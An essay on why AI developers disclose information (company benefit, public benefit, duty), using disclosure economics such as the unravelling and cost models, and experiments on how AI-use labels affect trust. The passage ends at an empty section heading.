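# Instrumental and principled justifications for AI transparency, and which ones last

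## What kinds of reasons are given for AI transparency?

AI transparency means making information about an AI system, or about the company that develops it, available to people outside the company. This information can cover the data used to train the system, the tests its developer ran, the accidents it has caused, or the fact that a chat agent is a program. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines that found a consensus forming on five principles, including transparency.

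Supporters of AI transparency give different reasons for it. Some say that disclosure makes people trust a company, which brings it customers. Some say that it protects the public. Others say that people have a right to the information, whatever the consequences. While disclosure is cheap and popular, all of these reasons lead to the same practice. Supporters only have to choose between them when a disclosure begins to lose the company money.

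### What developers disclose, and to whom

AI developers' disclosures come in seven main forms, and the usual readers differ from one to the next.

| Form | Contents | Usual readers |
|---|---|---|
| System card (at some companies, "model card") | A model's capabilities, test results and known risks, published with the model | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| Safety framework | The developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them | Regulators, researchers, other developers |
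| Training data and compute | Where the data came from and how much computing power the training took | Researchers, copyright holders, regulators |
| Incident reports | Accidents, misuse and security failures | Regulators, the people affected, other developers |
| AI labels | A notice that a person is dealing with an AI system, or that AI produced a text or image | Users and audiences |
| Visible reasoning | The working that a model writes out before its answer | Users, safety researchers |
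| Outside evaluators' findings | Results of tests by people whom the developer does not employ | Customers, regulators, the public |

A developer may show its test results to a regulator in confidence, publish them on its website, or publish them and also accept criticism and penalties from outsiders. *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), a paper on trust in scientists, calls these degrees of engagement mere transparency, publicity and accountability. AI companies differ a good deal in how open they are. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of an annual index from Stanford and other universities, IBM was the only one of thirteen companies to give outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data. The researchers found the industry as a whole opaque about training data, training compute,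 how people use the models, and how the models affect society.

Transparency is different from openness, though people often use the words as synonyms. A model is open if its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose almost nothing about how it built the model or what risks it found. Stanford HAI described DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba this way, while IBM and AI21 Labs published weights and also disclosed a great deal of other information.

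Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, separates "functional" transparency, which concerns the inner workings of a system, from "outward" transparency, which concerns the relations between the system, its developers, its users and the media. Humans wrote the rules for older AI programs, and anyone with the code could in principle follow them. A machine-learning system can be opaque without anyone choosing it, because it derives its own rules from data and its developers can quickly lose track of how it works. A company cannot disclose workings it does not understand, but it knows which tests it ran and where it got its data, and can choose whether to disclose them. Walmsley also discusses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, whose for-profit owner chooses to keep the calculation a trade secret even though judges in several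 US states may take the scores into account at sentencing.

### Two instrumental reasons and a principled one

A reason to disclose is instrumental if it depends on the effects of disclosure, and principled if it does not. Hudson, in *The Value of Open Governance*, makes this distinction for governments. On the intrinsic argument, people have a right to open government "regardless of its outcomes", while on the instrumental argument, openness is worth having because it leads to, say, less corruption or greater prosperity. Vaughn, in *Transparency in the Administration of Laws*, gives three justifications: effective administration, open government and human rights. Neither scheme includes the discloser's own profit, presumably because government departments are not supposed to make one.

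For companies, "instrumental" covers two reasons for transparency that can conflict, so each should have its own name.

A *company-benefit reason* for disclosure is that it brings the company trust, customers, talent, investment or lighter regulation. The most familiar version is that transparency builds trust, and trust increases adoption. Ordish and colleagues describe how this argument took hold in health care. In one survey, 47% of consumers trusted digital health products overall, but only 7% trusted algorithmic tools for diagnosis. The concern was that useful applications "could be undermined or curtailed by misunderstanding, scepticism, or poor messaging". An engineers' association, a European Commission expert group and a British health agency all responded by calling for more transparency. Patients may also gain from adoption if the products are good, but the argument depends on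 people's willingness to use the product and would work just as well if the product were mediocre.

A *public-benefit reason* for disclosure is that it serves other people, for example by reducing accidents or informing regulators. Stanford HAI calls the sharing of information from inside AI companies "an essential public good", and the purposes it lists are corporate governance, the mitigation of harm and robust oversight, not higher sales. Disclosure that benefits the public may not benefit the company. For example, Walmsley cites an investigation which found that the COMPAS program was almost twice as likely to give a high-risk label to Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend as to white defendants who did not. This information is clearly useful to defendants and judges, but it is hard to see what the program's owner would gain by volunteering it.

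A *duty-based reason* for disclosure is that the company owes somebody the information, whether or not disclosing it does any good in that case. The European Commission's expert group wrote that people have "the right to be informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A caller who would have been content with a machine still has that right. Similarly, a recital (an explanatory preamble) to the EU's data protection regulation states that a person subject to an automated decision has the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

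Real documents mix the three kinds of reasons. The expert group placed its right to be informed under transparency, which it valued as an element in delivering trustworthy AI. Informing users is therefore both something they are owed and a means to an end. This mixture is old. *The Battle over Transparency*, the introduction to a book on access to information, describes a human rights argument that combines pragmatic and moral claims.

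Trust can be an instrumental reason of either kind, depending on what a person wants from it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ordish and colleagues follow, holds that the point of transparency is to supply the evidence people need "to place or refuse trust intelligently". So if a company publishes an honest account of a weak product and customers leave, the disclosure has worked for the customers, even though it has failed for a company that wanted to win their trust.

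### The counterfactual test

When several reasons favour the same act, one question helps to separate them. Would the discloser still disclose if it lost by doing so?

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the classic example. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can buy from him safely, and this is also good for trade. Kant argues that an observer cannot infer from the prices that the shopkeeper acts from duty, because self-interest explains them just as well. To find out, the observer would have to see what the shopkeeper did when fairness was bad for trade.

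David Hume had already described a cleverer character, the "sensible knave" of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), who accepts that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating only where it is safe. Hume doubted that any argument would convert such a person, though he also thought that knaves tend to overreach eventually and ruin their own reputations. For disclosure, the knave is more worrying than the shopkeeper because he still looks honest while he cheats. If a shopkeeper stops being fair once fairness is no longer profitable, customers will notice that his prices have changed.

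Suppose an AI developer sells law firms a model that extracts dates and sums from long contracts. An internal test shows that the model makes a mistake in one contract out of eight, and no outsider has run such a test. The sales team expects that publishing the figure would lose the company more business than a reputation for candour could win back.

If the company has been disclosing for its own benefit, it now has no reason to publish. It could stop issuing system cards, as the shopkeeper might drop his fixed prices. More likely, it will act like the knave and issue the next card on schedule, with many results on other tasks but without the contract test. Readers will not be able to tell whether the company left the test out or never ran it.

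If the company acts for the public's benefit, it has to consider the missed deadlines and wrong sums that the law firms and their clients would suffer. That may well be enough to make it publish, but a sincere company could still decide not to. It could repair the model first, warn the law firms privately, or reason that the firms would only switch to a rival that has a worse model and publishes nothing, so that candour would lead to more mistakes overall. These are all arguments about effects, and a public-benefit reason for publishing can be defeated by a good argument about effects. Walmsley makes a respectable argument of the same form, that where a system's inner workings are hard to explain, the power to contest its decisions may secure fairness without transparency. If so, part of the instrumental case for transparency lapses.

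Duty-based reasons can be harder to dismiss than the others, but they can also cover fewer people. If the company owes the law firms the figure because they pay for the model and rely on it, it still owes them the figure if it loses sales, or if most of the lawyers turn out to check every contract by hand anyway. But this duty is only to the firms, so the company might fulfill it with a private letter to each client, without telling the public.

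Let B be the company's gain from publishing, C its cost of publishing, and S the benefit to everyone else. Let w be the weight the company gives to a dollar of other people's benefit compared with a dollar of its own. A company moved only by its own benefit publishes when B − C is above zero. A company also moved by the public's benefit publishes when B − C + wS is above zero. A company moved by duty publishes unless the cost to itself or others is high enough to excuse it. To apply the counterfactual test, we make B − C negative. Suppose publishing the error rate would cost the developer a net $2 million and save the law firms and their clients $5 million. A company with w at 0.5 publishes, because it values that saving at $2.5 million, which is more than its net cost. A company with w at 0.3 also gives weight to the public's benefit, but it doesn't publish because it values the saving at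 only $1.5 million.

The test depends on what "lost by doing so" means. The shopkeeper loses a little each time he declines to cheat a child, but he gains over the year. Similarly, a developer might accept lost sales this quarter because admitting a weakness makes its later claims about its strengths more credible. That is still a company-benefit reason, so the test separates such reasons from others only if the company expects to lose overall, over whatever period it cares about.

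### Heald and Birkinshaw

Scholars of public administration debated instrumental and principled justifications for government transparency well before anyone debated them for AI developers. *Transparency: The Key to Better Governance?* (2006), edited by Christopher Hood and David Heald, presents both positions.

Heald called one of the chapters "Transparency as an instrumental value" and has held that view since. *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022) explains that if transparency is a means to other things, it will sometimes conflict with them, and somebody has to trade it off against privacy, confidentiality, anonymity and security. Heald draws the relation between transparency and the effectiveness of government as a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. Optimists and pessimists disagree about where the peak lies. Past it, ministers who know they are being watched play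 to the audience, and a change of mind becomes an embarrassing U-turn. On this view, reducing transparency is sometimes right. Heald's example is the British government's decision to drop a rule that made listed companies report their finances every quarter, after a review concluded that the rule encouraged short-term thinking.

Patrick Birkinshaw, a lawyer, argued in the same volume that access to government information should count as a human right. Birkinshaw saw it as useful because it helps people exercise other rights, such as free speech and access to justice, and makes officials accountable. But he also considered it important in itself, as "the right to know how government operates on our behalf".

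Birkinshaw and Heald differ less than they may seem to. Birkinshaw accepts limits on the right, such as protecting the identities of informers, and Heald strongly advocates openness about public money. But Heald considers evidence that a disclosure's drawbacks outweigh its benefits a good reason to end it, while Birkinshaw considers such evidence irrelevant unless the disclosure harms something important enough to limit a right.

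People who call transparency a right may still be justifying it instrumentally. McDonagh (2013), in *The Right to Information in International Human Rights Law*, draws on the philosopher Leif Wenar to explain that a right can be justified by the nature of the person who holds it or by the consequences we want it to produce. Human rights bodies have mostly taken the second approach, recognising a right to information where it serves some other right. McDonagh thinks this may limit the right's development. If the right depends on how the information will be used, people who can't show a use for it may be refused. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee turned away an activist who had asked Kyrgyzstan for information on death sentences, partly because he had not explained why he personally needed it. In 2011, on nearly identical facts, the committee held that a person need not prove a direct interest.

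Birkinshaw's argument is harder to apply to companies because it relies on the words "on our behalf", and an AI developer does not act on the public's behalf in the way a government does. Heald says societies ask less of private firms because they do not usually spend tax money and because a competitive market needs some commercial secrecy. In AI ethics, Hayes (2020), in *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, also classes transparency as an instrumental value, a state of affairs that helps people to acquire knowledge. But in Heald's view, private firms can also owe disclosure in return for something they receive. The law gives large firms limited liability, which protects their owners' other assets, and Heald sees compulsory financial reports as the counterpart of that privilege. Whether AI developers owe the public anything comparable is a separate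 moral question.

Pozen argues in *Seeing Transparency More Clearly* that transparency is neither a coherent ideal in itself nor a straightforward means to the goals of government. Scholars, in Pozen's view, should study particular policies in their settings. This is good advice for AI, where it makes more sense to ask for the reasons behind a given disclosure than behind transparency in general. The word covers both a notice to a telephone caller and a figure for training compute. The caller plausibly has a right to the notice, while the case for disclosing the compute figure is nearly all about consequences.

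### What a company says, what moves it, and what would justify it

"The reason for a disclosure" can mean the reason the company states, the motive it acts on, or the reason that would justify the disclosure, even if no one at the company has thought of it.

Stated reasons and motives can differ for decades. Heald describes Britain's public-private partnerships, in which private firms finance and build public works. For more than 25 years, the Treasury denied that their purpose was to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet and said that they gave better value for money. In May 2018, the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that keeping the liabilities off the balance sheet had been the key motivation. Outsiders had long suspected this but could not have proved it from the official statements.

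The motive for an action can also differ from its justification. Kant's shopkeeper treats his customers honestly, as he should, but does so because it is good for business. Similarly, a developer might publish its model's error rate on contracts purely to embarrass a rival with a worse one. Law firms would still receive a figure they were entitled to, so they would have no cause to complain about the motive unless it later faded and the developer stopped publishing.

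A company's motives are also harder to identify than one person's. The engineers who write a system card may believe that the public has a right to it, the lawyers may approve it because it reassures regulators, and the chief executive may tolerate it because large customers ask for it. If those customers stop asking, the engineers will still believe in publishing the card, but their belief may no longer be enough to get it published.

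### The erosion hypothesis

A disclosure erodes when a company that made or promised it ends, narrows or delays it, or weakens it without saying so. The erosion hypothesis predicts that, once disclosures harm a company more than they help it, those made for company-benefit reasons will erode soonest and most often, followed by those made for public-benefit reasons and then those made for duty-based reasons. It makes no prediction about disclosures that still benefit the company, so a company-benefit disclosure could last as long as the benefit does.

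The hypothesis depends on what "reason" means. If it means motive, the claim about company-benefit disclosures is close to a truism, because a company that discloses only for gain will stop when there is no gain, unless habit, law or a miscalculation keeps it going. If it means the stated reason, the hypothesis is an empirical claim and may well be false, because a company can easily cite duty to justify anything. If it means the justifying reason, the hypothesis concerns what critics can say once disclosure no longer benefits the company. They can tell a company that it is breaking a duty, but it is much harder to reproach a company for ending something that it only ever described as good business.

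A fair test of the stated-reason version needs cases with three features. First, the company gave its reason before the disclosure began to hurt its interests, since a reason given afterwards may be an excuse. Second, there is some independent evidence that the disclosure did hurt its interests. Third, somebody has compared the contents over time, because a disclosure can shrink while its title stays the same. Heald distinguishes nominal transparency, which is apparent compliance with the rules, from effective transparency, which requires an audience that can obtain, understand and use the information. The two can rise together for years and then diverge as organisations learn how to report in approved ways. Counting the companies that publish system cards would miss this gap, which Heald calls a transparency illusion.

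Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Disclosures that companies justified by their own benefit might survive hard times about as well as the rest, perhaps because withdrawing a disclosure attracts more attention than quietly continuing it. Companies might also drop disclosures they described as a matter of principle just as fast once those disclosures hurt them. The most damaging finding would be that survival depends on something else, such as a legal requirement, low cost, or how easily outsiders can spot an omission, and that the reason makes no difference between disclosures that are alike in those respects.

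The hypothesis could also look true when it is false. Companies may describe disclosure as a duty only when it doesn't hurt their business. Those disclosures would last anyway, but a researcher who only counted which disclosures lasted would conclude that the principle was the reason. Disclosures that hurt the company are more informative. In the law firm example, a researcher would want to know what the developer said about its system cards before it ran the contract test, and whether the next card includes the error rate.

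## When does disclosure pay a company, and when does it stop paying?

According to an economic theory called unravelling, which dates from around 1980, self-interest alone makes every firm disclose, even those with bad products, if disclosure is free and buyers can check it. Much of the later research on voluntary disclosure is about why real firms stay silent anyway. Each explanation identifies something that can change and lead a company to stop a disclosure it was making for its own benefit.

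### Unravelling

If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, both sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have good reason to keep quiet. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that the problem disappears if sellers can make statements that buyers can check after the sale.

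Grossman's example is a seller of closed boxes that could each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can infer that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

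The same thing can happen in steps. Suppose there are many firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm discloses, every product sells for 50, so every firm above 50 gains by proving its quality. Once those firms do, buyers know that the rest lie between 0 and 50 and will pay them only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then disclose. The price paid to the remaining firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a firm of quality 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

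Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds many separate facts about a product and faces a buyer of "extreme skepticism". Grossman assumed a monopolist who would never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading the buyer. If even this seller discloses everything, a law against lying makes a law that compels disclosure unnecessary.

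### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes, that this could be the cost of producing and verifying the information, or the harm done when competitors use it. Even a small cost stops the unravelling before it reaches the weakest firms, so those firms don't disclose.

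Suppose the same firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs each of them c. A firm of quality q that discloses ends up with q − c. If all firms below some threshold T stay silent, their average quality is T/2, so buyers pay T/2 for a silent product. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Threshold (2c) | Firms that disclose | Price of a silent product |
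|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 40% | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | None | 50 |

As the cost of disclosure rises, the weakest firms stop disclosing first, which makes it easier for better firms to stop too. Consider a firm of quality 50. When disclosure costs 10, the firm nets 40 by disclosing and would get 10 by staying silent. When disclosure costs 30, it would net 20 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, so it stops. If products from silent firms still sold for 10, it would keep disclosing even at the higher cost. But the silent group now includes some decent firms, so buyers pay more for products from silent firms.

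Smith also points out that disclosure doesn't change the average price across all firms, which in this example is always 50. It only moves money from weaker firms to stronger ones, so the cost of disclosing is a loss to the firms as a group. They would be better off, on average, if they could all commit to saying nothing, but buyers would then have no way to pick the better products. Society may also lose from this silence, because when a disclosure costs a firm money by teaching its rivals something, the rivals benefit.

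### When buyers misread silence

Firms sometimes stay silent even when disclosure costs them nothing. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Investors who hear nothing can't tell these managers from the ones hiding bad news, so firms that hide bad news keep a higher share price than they would if they disclosed it.

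In the example with quality from 0 to 100 and free disclosure, if one firm in nine has no test results, firms that do have results stay silent when their quality is below 25. If one firm in four has no results, the threshold rises to about 33. Smith shows that in this model the threshold never reaches average quality, so firms with above-average results always disclose them.

The developer that found a mistake in one contract out of eight is in this position, because its customers don't know whether it ran the test. But a developer obviously knows where it got its training data and how much computing power it used, so buyers can't explain its silence by assuming it doesn't know. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, disclosure costs are the more likely reason for withholding it, and gives the example of companies that redact contracts they must file with the US securities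 regulator.

Buyers may also have limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of a salesman's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes the rest are less favourable, but never learns what they are. A developer can be similarly selective in a long system card if its readers look at only a few headline scores.

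All of these models assume that buyers reason correctly about silence, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender with private information could reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and those who expected more credulity withheld more.

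A minority of trusting buyers can be enough to keep some firms silent, even when disclosure is free. Suppose a quarter of buyers ignore silence and pay 50 for any product without a disclosure, while the rest correctly infer quality from silence. A silent firm's average price then settles at 20, and the bottom fifth of firms disclose nothing.

### An experiment with AI lemons

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of unknown quality. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. The good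 systems were right 90% of the time, and the bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time.

The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems (three, six or nine) and the amount of disclosure. Some people saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label. Accuracy was high for every good system, but also for a third of the lemons, whose flaws were in their training data. The last group, tested only in the market with nine lemons, saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. After each decision, everyone learned whether the answer was right and then saw ten new systems, so nobody could stick with one that had worked.

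The accuracy label led people to choose better systems, but not to use AI more. With or without the label, people delegated about 60% of decisions in the market with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. With six lemons, the label should have led people to delegate more, because a randomly chosen system was right 45% of the time and one with a high label 65%, while the researchers expected people to be right 55% of the time alone. People earned more with the label because they avoided more lemons. The gain was about 36 coins per ten decisions with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer, but there was no clear gain with nine.

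Full disclosure increased the use of AI, but by less than it should have. People who could see which system was good still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average, the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30.

People who saw no labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not significantly improve with experience. They adjusted their use of AI in the right direction, but by far too little.

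These results weaken the argument that transparency pays because it increases adoption. The label shifted customers from bad systems to good ones without increasing overall adoption, so it gave makers of good systems a reason to disclose and makers of bad ones a reason not to. The experiment can't show whether real companies would have disclosed, since the sellers were simulated, prices were fixed and the labels were always accurate. It also doesn't test unravelling, because in the market without labels no system had a label, so people had no reason to suspect one more than another. Other experiments examine the separate question of whether labels change people's trust in AI.

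### What changes the sums for an AI developer

Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides on the model, defines the cost of disclosure broadly. It arises when competitors, shareholders, employees or others could use the information in ways that harm the firm. For an AI developer, c could rise for at least four reasons:

- **Copying:** A rival that reads how a model was trained can skip the experiments that failed.
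- **Lawsuits:** A list of training sources tells copyright holders whether they have a case.
- **Security:** An account of how testers got past a model's safeguards may help an attacker do the same.
- **Bad publicity:** Journalists can quote an alarming test result from a system card, while a rival that never ran the test gets no headlines.

These losses are larger for some disclosures than for others. Smith distinguishes good news that helps only the firm from good news that also helps its competitors. Rivals learn from a high score on a test of contract reading that they are behind, but not how to catch up, so the developer becomes more attractive to customers and loses little. The developer loses more by revealing a training method that would work just as well for a rival. A company that discloses only for its own benefit can therefore be expected to keep publishing its scores long after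 it has stopped describing its methods.

This also complicates the rule that the weakest firms stop disclosing first. Smith says the simple model is commonly criticized for giving every firm the same cost of disclosure. A firm with a better method presumably faces a higher cost, because its method is more worth copying. Smith cites a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which outsiders are more likely to act against a firm when its news is better. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling results, so the best firms stay silent along with the worst.

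The gain from disclosure can also shrink while its cost stays the same. Suppose that half of a developer's revenue comes from customers who have built their own software around its model and won't switch models because of a system card. Only the other half responds to disclosure, so the gain is half as large. If this is true of every firm, the threshold doubles from 2c to 4c, and at c = 10 the share of firms that disclose falls from 80% to 60%.

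Disclosure can also stop paying when products become similar in quality. If all the firms improve until quality ranges only from 80 to 100, buyers will pay 90 for a product they know nothing about, so even the best firm can raise its price by only 10 by disclosing. A disclosure cost of 10, which kept one firm in five from disclosing when products varied widely, now deters practically all of them. Disclosure can therefore fall even when firms have no more to hide than before, though buyers would find it hard to tell why it fell.

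### Repeated dealings and the risk of exposure

Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. Those models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, describe reputations and brand names as private devices that give sellers a reason to keep their promises when no court will enforce them. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises their mechanism in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of production, and they keep quality high to avoid losing those profits.

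The same reasoning can apply to candour. Suppose that publishing the error rate on contracts would cost the developer a net $2 million this year. Its reputation for honesty brings in an extra $1 million a year in sales, and it expects to be in business for another ten years, so being caught hiding the error rate would cost it $10 million, ignoring interest. If the chance of being caught is 25%, hiding the error rate has an expected cost of $2.5 million, so the company publishes. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $1 million, so it keeps quiet. It also keeps quiet at a 25% chance if it expects to be in business for only four more years.

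Reputation can therefore keep a company disclosing through several bad years. But it works best for facts that outsiders would probably discover anyway. Any law firm can check a few hundred contracts by hand and estimate the error rate, but hardly anyone outside the company can reconstruct its list of training sources. Reputation also works less well for a company in financial trouble, which may care more about surviving this year than about its good name in ten years.

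### A penalty for silence, and a duty to speak

The cost model has no penalty for silence, but it is easy to add one. Let d be what a firm loses by staying silent, such as a fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, or the money its managers would give up to avoid a bad conscience. A silent firm now ends up with T/2 − d, and the threshold becomes 2(c − d). At c = 30, a penalty of 20 lowers the threshold from 60 to 20, so 80% of firms disclose instead of 40%. If d is at least as large as c, every firm discloses.

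If the penalty for nondisclosure applies only to bad news, buyers may start to treat silence as a good sign, and firms with good news then have less reason to announce it.

Any fixed penalty also stops working if the cost of disclosure, c, rises far enough. With the penalty d at 20, only 20% of firms disclose when c reaches 60, and none do when it reaches 70. Doubling the penalty to 40 raises that cutoff to 90. A firm that treats disclosure as an absolute duty keeps disclosing however high c rises, because it does not weigh the cost.

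Few people believe in duties that absolute, but a duty can still differ from a large d. A penalty is weighed against all of c, whatever c consists of, while someone with a duty can accept some costs as excuses and reject others. They might agree that a developer should not publish instructions for defeating its safeguards, and still deny that lost sales are a reason to hide an error rate. A manager who would be ashamed to hide the error rate, but would do it for enough money, has only a finite d, even if the manager calls it a duty.

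Disclosing out of duty can be expensive. At c = 30, a firm of quality 20 that discloses on principle earns −10, instead of the 30 it would have earned by staying silent. Its owners may not tolerate this for long. Its disclosure also puts no pressure on other firms in this model, because buyers judge silence by the quality of the firms that remain silent. If half the firms at every level of quality disclosed out of duty, the other half would still stay silent whenever their quality was below 60.

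## Do AI disclosures win trust or change how far people rely on AI?

The most familiar argument that transparency benefits companies is that it builds trust, which increases adoption. Researchers have tested both steps by showing a disclosure to a random subset of people and comparing them with those who saw none. Trust means what people say or feel about a source, while reliance means how far their decisions and beliefs follow it. The two can differ, as when a driver says she distrusts her satnav but still follows its directions.

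Most of this research concerns labels that disclose AI use, such as a note that a chatbot is a program or that a designer used an image generator. System cards and other company reports have readers with more expertise, who may respond differently from online volunteers shown a banner. The experiments still matter because the argument that transparency benefits the discloser usually rests on a general claim about honesty and trust.

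### Trust in people who admit to using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which people judged a supervisor, a professor, an analyst, an artist or an investment fund that either disclosed using AI or did not. People consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an account from the researchers' university. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

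The penalty appeared whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI was used only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output, didn't remove it. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Schilke and Reimann think it arises because people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate.

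Schilke describes the result as a trade-off in which the penalty for what someone reveals can outweigh the credit for revealing it. On this reading, people value candour, but less than they mind the use of AI. A developer that publishes an excellent test score should escape the penalty because it reveals nothing discreditable, but one that admits to a mistake in one contract out of eight probably would not.

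People lost even more trust when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. This partly restores the prudential case for honesty, and the researchers' summary, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), suggests that being upfront may be the better policy. As with the developer protecting its reputation, the strength of the case depends on the chance of getting caught. If a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting to AI use and 40% by being exposed, silence is the better bet as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure would lose her only 25%, that threshold rises to 80%. The researchers suggest that employers who make disclosure compulsory can motivate compliance with tools such as AI detectors, which would raise the chance of exposure.

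Advertisers face a similar penalty. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes Patil and Rice's analysis of eight studies, which included data from Meta. Disclosing AI use lowered an advertisement's click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points, because people took it as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was also poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker for advertisements that emphasised the efficiency of machines. This fits Schilke's view that the penalty depends on what the disclosure reveals.

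The wording of a disclosure can change the size of the penalty. People find messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted", according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. A company that discloses for its own benefit will therefore prefer "AI-assisted" if it can choose the wording, even if a model did nearly all of the work.

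### Ratings and certificates

Labels that rate an AI product are closer to company reporting, and some of them raise trust. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria a series of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label rating how well they met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Higher ratings increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they said they would pay. The ratings had no effect on people's opinion of the brand, so a good rating for one product may do little to help the company's other products.

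People judged a product with no label about the same as one with a yellow label, in a series that also had red and green labels. This is a problem for the unravelling theory, which depends on buyers assuming the worst when a label is missing. If buyers always treat an unlabelled product as average, firms with below-average products can hide their ratings, and the unravelling stops after its first step. However, Pfeuffer's participants had no particular reason to think that a maker had chosen to hide its rating, so they might be more suspicious of a missing label in a real shop.

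Certificates were far less successful in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, in which Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no further information about its quality, a second had one with a certificate from a reliable agency, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it would take their preferences into account, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. Neither the certificate nor the proof made much difference to trust. The group with the proof did invest more, a median of €65,000 against €50,000, but the researchers report this only as a description of their sample. News that the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more than any assurance given beforehand.

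Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of people with experience of automated advisers called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. But what people say they want from a disclosure may be a poor guide to how they will respond to it.

The two experiments' results may differ because of their designs. Pfeuffer's participants each saw good, middling and bad ratings, while each person in the investment experiment saw a single adviser and had nothing to compare it with. Pfeuffer also points out that people may not know how to interpret a missing certificate, since the product may have failed the test or never taken it. In both experiments the products were imaginary and no one risked any money. In the experiment on AI lemons, where people chose among AI systems for real payment, an accuracy label led them to better systems without increasing their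 overall use of AI.

### Averages and their spread

Meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, find small average effects and very large differences between studies. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises one on AI-generated misinformation, covering 60 effects from 24 publications and 33,801 people. Labels modestly reduced the credibility of content on average, but their effects varied too widely with medium, design and context for anyone to rely on labels alone.

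A larger body of research compares people's responses to AI with their responses to a human in the same role. Across 440 comparisons from 172 studies, with about 76,000 people, the average response to AI is 0.21 standard deviations less favourable. That average is fairly certain (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29), but the effect in any new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.20 standard deviations against AI to 0.78 in its favour. If the effects follow a bell curve, people prefer the AI in about a third of settings.

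The aversion to AI has also weakened. It averaged 0.42 standard deviations in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in studies since 2020. The penalty for admitting to AI use may therefore be temporary, and a company that hides its AI use today could be protecting itself from a prejudice its customers are losing.

Given this spread, a company can't tell from the average whether a disclosure would win or lose it customers, so it would have to test the disclosure on its own customers. If it discloses only for its own benefit, it would then keep the disclosures that did well.

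### Labels and persuasion

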